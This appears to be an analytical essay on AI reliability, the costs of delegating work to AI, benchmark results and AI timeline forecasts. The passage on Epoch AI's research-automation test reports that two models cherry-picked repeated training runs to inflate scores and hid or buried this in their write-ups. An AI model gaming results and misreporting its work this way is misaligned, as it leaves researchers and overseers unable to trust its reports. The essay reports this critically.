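Being able to check answers easily doesn't make up for a missing ability, however. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 on the benchmark run and further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and brought the number of resolved conjectures to five. The model resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and the other three in only some attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none.

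Larger projects have had similar success rates. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. They guess very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each problem that yielded no result cost the same, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

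AI models have transformed mathematics even though they fail on most of the open problems they attempt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that models, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all, while working with internal Claude models.

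Even when a proof is in Lean, a person must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. That can be much quicker than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, but the formal statement is nine lines long. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Translating a proof into Lean used to be a big job, but models are taking that over too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

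### Paid projects

Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean, so people have to judge it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. They took a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200.

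An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it acceptable and at least as good. A project passes if most of the evaluators say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, argued that this hadn't happened, and described an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. The index supports his account of 2025, but the top score then rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, to the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That was about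 twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

The delegation formula gives a rough estimate of how often a model must succeed for delegation to save money. Mazeika's evaluators took 11.4 minutes per judgment on average, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour. If an attempt costs $50 (a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40), the model needs a success rate of 31% on a $200 project. Manus's success rate was far below that, and Claude Fable 5.2's is above it.

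Even at a 41.3% success rate, the average cost falls only 11%, from $200 to about $179, because the client pays for the attempt and the check on every project and for a freelancer on most of them. The client would save a larger share on more expensive projects if the model succeeded on them as often, but it may not. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

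A real client would also find the work harder to check than the evaluators did, because the client wouldn't have a professional's finished version to compare it with. Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious. Of the AI submissions, 18% had technical problems such as corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, like a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. As models improve, the remaining failures will probably look more like good work and take longer to find. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as AI submissions become more complex, and suggest giving them more time.

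The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean a model could do all remote work. But a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work either, so human level on this index is presumably below 100%.

### Why GDPval gives a higher share

The same kind of model does much better on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, in which experts compare a model's work with a person's on set tasks from a wide range of professions. In October 2025, when no agent could pass more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near parity with people on GDPval.

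One reason for the gap is the type of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index has much more video, audio and design work. Agents tested on it often failed because they couldn't check their own work, for example whether a house looked the same in each rendering.

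The other reason is that a client buys a whole project, so success rates on its parts multiply, as in the ten-step problem. A model that matches a professional half the time on each of five independent parts will match one on all five only about 3% of the time. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports a similarly low top score, 3% by Claude Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects that draw on a company's shared background information.

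GDPval is therefore a better guide to how often a model can help with part of a job, while the Remote Labor Index is a better guide to how often someone can hand a model the whole job. Neither measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

### More code, fewer extra products

The difference between pieces and finished work also appears in what programmers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using Microsoft's records of which AI tools they had adopted. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

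The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The first raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage of production:

| Measure | Level with all three generations (1 = without AI tools) |
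|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

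Developers who adopt a tool may have been about to do more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Releases are also a crude measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year even if AI doubles what goes into each one, so the 30% figure could be too low. The figures for app use avoid this problem, but they leave out the software that companies build for themselves.

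### How the slowest step limits output

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release.

Imagine a project that takes ten days of work, four for coding and six for everything else. If AI makes the coding instant, the project takes six days and the team can finish 67% more projects. No further improvement in coding can raise that figure. In general, if AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest as before, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s):

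| Share of work automated | Output |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |

On this account, automating a fifth of all work makes the economy moderately richer, and most of the transformation comes from automating the last tenth. The formula also assumes that people can move freely to the steps that remain. If only a few senior engineers can review code and they are already busy, instant coding might not raise output at all.

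Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that extra code is useless without extra human work to go with it, and higher values mean that code can increasingly stand in for that work. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25, which is low. In a simple version with one human step and equal weights, the formula is

output = [(c^(−3) + r^(−3))/2]^(−1/3),

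where c is the amount of code and r is the amount of human review, both equal to 1 before AI. Raising c to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26%. If human review doubled as well, output would rise by 127%.

Mathematical proofs can be easy to check, but understanding and applying them is still a bottleneck. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions to the main preprint server have doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of the extra work is hard to quantify. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas, some of them practical, once they understood them. A correct proof adds little outside mathematics until then, unless AI also takes over the work of understanding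 and applying it.

### Reorganizing the work

The usual reply is that bottlenecks depend on how companies organize work, and that companies will change this. Factories had to reorganize before electricity made them much more productive. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips while companies pay for new methods and training, then rises when these start to produce results.

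*AI's Reliability Gap* accepts part of this but cites the GitHub study as a problem for it. Software developers adopted AI early and have worked hard to integrate it, but their gains in finished products are still modest. The objection has some force, though developers had used the newer agents for little more than a year when the study came out in May 2026. Companies took far longer to reorganize around electricity.

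Under the delegation formula, a company could lower the success rate it needs by reorganizing its work, without any improvement in the model. In the example where a tenth of failures go undetected and cost $10,000 each, the model needs a 93% success rate. If the company requires a manager's approval for large payments, and this limits the damage from a missed error to $200, the required rate falls to 29%, though the managers' time would add some cost. The company could also make checks cheaper by writing automatic tests before the model starts, or by breaking the work into small steps that are easy to undo.

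Many companies already limit how far an agent can go alone. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These limits make an unreliable model usable, but they still require a person, so the human step still limits how much work gets done.

Removing the cap requires AI to take over the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint could loosen if future models write code that needs less review or do more of the later stages themselves. Code review is an obvious candidate because it is done on a computer and models can already do part of it. Other bottlenecks are harder for models to remove, such as the months a clinical trial takes or the hours people have for using apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps went unused because they were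 poor or because users hadn't found them yet. Better models could improve the apps, but faster coding would make new apps even harder to find.

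## How should the reliability gap weigh in a timeline forecast?

People still review, repair and finish much of the work models produce. A forecaster therefore has to decide how reliable AI must become before people no longer need to do this. In a forecast built on time horizons, this decision alone can move the forecast date by more than a year.

### Four choices in a horizon forecast

A horizon forecast depends on the length of task AI must be able to do, the success rate it must reach, how fast horizons grow, and an allowance for the difference between tests and real work. If a model's horizon at the required success rate is H, the target length is T and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

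d × log₂(T/H).

Suppose the target is a task that takes a person one working month, or 167 hours. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. They give these waits:

| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 14 months | 25 months |
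| 80% | 7.3 | 29 months | 51 months |

The dates range from April 2027 to May 2030. METR's later corrections to the horizons change each wait by at most two months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and its more recent estimates are close to four months.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% takes 3.8 more doublings here, because the 50% horizon is 14 times as long as the 80% horizon. The target length doesn't affect this difference. If the target were a working year of 2,000 hours, both rows would need another 3.6 doublings, and the stricter standard would still add 15 months at the faster pace.

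The delay stays fixed only while the two horizons double at the same rate. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months but the 80% horizon doubles every five. The delay is then 22 months for a month-long task and 26 months for a year-long one. If the 80% horizon instead doubles every three months, the delay falls to 8 months for the month-long task and 4 months for the year-long one.

So far the gap has widened from a ratio of roughly five for older OpenAI models to about ten for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That adds one doubling, or four months at the faster pace, though part of the change may come from how METR fits its curves.

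The required success rate depends on how easily someone can catch the failures, as the delegation formula shows. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that can test every attempt automatically, while even 80% may be too low for one that can't. The same model could therefore be ready for one job years before it is ready for another of the same length.

The allowance for real work can also be measured in doublings. The more cautious version of Naam's comparison put horizons on employees' real tasks at a quarter to an eighth of METR's, which adds two or three doublings, or 8 to 12 months at the faster pace. His own multiples of 33 and 41 would add about 20 months. If the gap is growing, as his figures for OpenAI suggest, a fixed allowance is not enough, and the forecaster should use the slower growth rate measured on real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people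 who skip this step and take the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

### From horizons to speed-ups

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, though their median dates were somewhat later. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

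The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, updates its forecast by comparing the scenario with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method has no separate term for reliability, so unreliable models push back the forecast dates only if they slow something the group measures.

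The group's mathematical model, the AI Futures Model, did include reliability at first. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each forecaster chose the 80% horizon it would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time to four months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

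Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Even so, if the doubling time stays at four months, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would not reach one working year until about September 2029. A median of mid-2028 therefore relies on the doublings getting faster. Forecasters disagree a lot about that assumption, and it can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

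Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted much of this criticism in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They wrote that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

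Uplift accounts for unreliability better than horizons do, because it measures failures by how much time people lose to them. If engineers spend half the time they save checking the model's code, the uplift is lower, without the forecaster having to choose a success rate. The group's third method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue, has a similar advantage, since customers presumably stop paying for a model whose mistakes cost more than it saves.

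The uplift from AI is hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at about 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR now considers its method unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Others run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an Automated Coder around September 2027. An uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

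All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project admits they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjusted the forecasting model's results for factors it might leave out. Halstead lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He worried, among other things, that an AI's technical skill could keep improving while shortcomings in its honesty and judgment held the work back, though he noted that the uplift trend should already reflect some of this.

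### The November revision

The group changed its forecast again in November, mainly because of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. The scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

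Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. Their methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher gave these results:

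| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

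The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods behind them rely heavily on METR's report and on one company's statements about itself. The methods also extrapolate from work that people were still checking. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work well without human researchers to catch its mistakes, and a speed-up measured while researchers are catching them doesn't show how close AI is to that.

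METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. The index may also miss slower progress on tasks without clear goals or checkable results, because most of its tests have both.

Epoch AI's public index shows a smaller change. The record in November 2026 was about 7 points above the trend line, but a pace 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 would have put it about 14 points above. This is a reason to give some weight to the lower end of METR's range. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because the two indices use different tests and Anthropic's covers internal models.

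### Two simpler forecasts

METR's simpler model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33. The main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This follows an S-curve as effective computation grows, where effective computation means computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₀/E)^v).

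Here E is the effective computation of the best AI, E₀ is the level at which it can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as E grows. People do the remaining tasks, so AI multiplies the labor going into research by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated. That share approaches 100% without reaching it. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

This model has no reliability parameter, but v plays a similar role. If v is 0.5, which is within Kwa's range, each tenfold cut in the share of work left to people takes about a hundred times more effective computation. Karpathy's march of nines follows the same pattern, with each nine requiring the same amount of progress. At the growth rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 1.8 years. Later hundredfold increases would take less time as automation sped up research.

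The November findings are hard to fit into this model, in which the speed of algorithmic progress rises with research labor raised to a power, plausibly 0.25. Making progress 1.7 times as fast would then take about 8.4 times as much labor (1.7⁴), so AI would have to be doing 88% of the tasks. Kwa had assumed between 25% and 50% for January. Either automation advanced extremely quickly in 2026, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, or labor matters more than the model assumes. The same calculation explains why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

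Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

A still simpler forecast from early 2026 extended the recent growth of 50% horizons, about tenfold a year, and gave a median of about three years to AGI. If the pace held through 2027, models would have horizons of about six months by early 2028. That would roughly double the speed of research at AI companies, and broadly human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. But the forecast was for growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly.

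This forecast doesn't account for reliability. At the same growth rate, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be only about three working weeks by early 2028. But the forecast has held up well so far. In November METR's doubling time was about 3.6 months, or almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown hadn't appeared on METR's tasks. Research speed seems to have doubled early, at least at Anthropic, when the best models had horizons of about a week. If METR's estimate is right, AI can speed up research well before it can reliably do a month of work alone.

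### Learning from real failures

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. He and Cotra debated the idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. An agent that books travel has to encounter real failures before it can learn to handle them. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects while the agent makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan thinks AI will eventually learn to handle unusual cases without special programming, but that much of this learning has to happen inside organizations doing real work.

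He pointed out that tools for writing research reports were already more useful than shopping agents. A bad purchase costs the user money, which is worse than a bad paragraph wasting a little of the reader's time.

This speed limit matters more for some jobs than others. Suppose a developer needs ten examples of a failure to fix it. If the failure happens once in a thousand uses, collecting ten examples takes about 10,000 uses. If it happens once in 100,000, it takes about a million. A popular coding tool could reach a million uses quickly, but no company will plan a million weddings to find such rare failures. The speed limit is therefore a strong argument about rare failures in slow or expensive work and a weak one about coding.

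Narayanan also said in 2025 that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation could solve reliability without innovation. Others argue more broadly that today's models need far more examples than people do and cope badly with anything new, so general AI will require new research. A common reply is that machines are so cheap and fast that they can replace a lot of human work even if they learn much less efficiently than people.

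If a breakthrough is necessary, the doublings formula doesn't apply, because no trend leads up to it. This possibility should widen a forecast rather than shift all of it later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that existing methods are enough and will succeed within four years. She gives the other 40% to AI needing a breakthrough that has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Her median is less than four years away, but she also gives about a 24% chance that it will take more than ten years, which a single date wouldn't show.

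Cotra replied to Narayanan that poor reliability may come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors or learning from small amounts of data. If models reached human level at these, developers might not have to slowly gain each additional nine of reliability by collecting failures.

Simple arithmetic supports her point about error correction. An agent that succeeds on 99% of steps finishes only 37% of hundred-step tasks. If it learned to catch and fix nine-tenths of its mistakes, it would finish about 90%, and that one general skill would replace thousands of separate fixes. Narayanan accepted that the gap between capability and reliability could close quickly, though he still thought it probably wouldn't.

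Narayanan and Cotra also discussed what would change his mind. He would count it as strong evidence if developers trained an AI to do something like wedding planning almost entirely in the lab and it worked in the real world. A general personal assistant that worked well out of the box within a year or two would also shift his views considerably. Cotra asked what he would think if AI companies' internal records showed them quickly handing broad responsibilities to AI, including team leadership and large spending decisions. Narayanan said this would "substantially change" his views. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest evidence so far to the records she described. It supports the part of her scenario about faster research, but a higher index score doesn't show that a company trusts AI with large spending decisions.

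### Could AI research go first?

Even if AI is unreliable at most jobs, it could shorten timelines by speeding up AI research. Researchers expect most of their ideas to fail, and an experiment can expose a bad idea using only some computing time, without harming anyone. Unreliable models that sped up this research could help build more reliable successors, which would then take on the jobs where failures do serious harm.

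In the doublings example, the stricter standard takes 3.8 extra doublings, or 15 months at four months each. If research went twice as fast, it would still take 3.8 doublings, but they would take less than eight months. Kokotajlo makes a related argument that the target length might only need to be long enough for an Automated Coder to reach "escape velocity", where it improves so fast that its horizon always stays ahead of the tasks it has to do. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands this reasoning, which is one reason his dates are later than Kokotajlo's.

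Success at checkable work has moved other forecasts less. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer describes raising the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, after AIs did much better than expected on huge software tasks that take little effort to check. The writer still thought full automation by then was unlikely.

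AI research also includes work that is hard to check. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Newsroom America makes a similar distinction about training, noting that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

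In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether a model could do the whole job. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

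Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15% of the gain, and Sol apparently got this by copying older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

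The argument that research tolerates failure assumes that experiments will expose bad ideas, but reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look like progress. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true value. Fresh runs by someone else would catch this, but they take more computation, and Epoch's researchers had to check every submission by hand. A model that honestly reported its failures would be much more useful for research than one with the same success rate that hid them.

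The test is still small. Its only target was a method good enough to publish. Nobody counted the ideas that failed before SDPO, or gave a human researcher the same budget and a single try. Two newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better, though they still didn't match it. Epoch takes this as a sign that models struggle both to find ideas and to carry them out. It also notes that the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

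*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases with a similar result. In each case, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's researchers graded the answer. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both answers. The agents' hardest problems were evidently in the research rather than the code.

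Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company credited this to more computation and investment. The model's documentation lists Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached, and FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

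A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, while AISI uses it for full automation without people. Under the article's weaker definition, his statement and the October one can both be true. AI's help might only offset the growing difficulty of further progress, leaving the index on its old trend. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October statement is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measurement.

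Google's steady index is a good reason not to apply METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry. Anthropic's speed-up could still be real, because the companies may use their models differently, and one company pulling ahead would be enough to bring the forecast forward. Some forecasters have already shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel, the podcaster who discussed the march of nines with Karpathy, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and adds that many sceptics remain.

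### What to ask about "human-level on X%"

A forecaster who reads that a model has reached human level on some percentage of tasks could ask:

1. Who chose the tasks, and which people did the model match? A rise from 20% to 40% on a list of exam questions says little about a forecast for the whole economy.
2. Does the model fail at the same tasks every time? If the failures move around, better reliability could remove them, and a trend may show how soon. If they stay put, the model may lack an ability that no trend predicts, and the forecast should have a longer tail.
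3. What success rate does the work need, given who or what will check it? The answer determines whether to extrapolate the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon or neither.
4. Is the gap between the lenient and strict standards growing? This takes at least two models tested in the same way. A steady gap adds a fixed number of doublings, and a growing one calls for a separate growth rate.
5. How much human time went into each success? Choosing the best samples, writing the prompt and checking the result all count. If the people's hours haven't fallen, the higher score hasn't yet replaced any of their work.
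6. Does the model report its own failures? If it hides them, the cost of checking may stay high even as the success rate rises.
7. Do the remaining failures slow down AI research? A model that can't plan a wedding may still help to build a better one. Poor choices of experiment and misleading results are more serious for a short timeline, because they affect the process that is supposed to fix everything else.
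8. Which result would have moved the forecast later? The forecaster should write this down before seeing the score. Otherwise it is easy to treat every success as a sign that AI is close and every failure as something the next model will fix.
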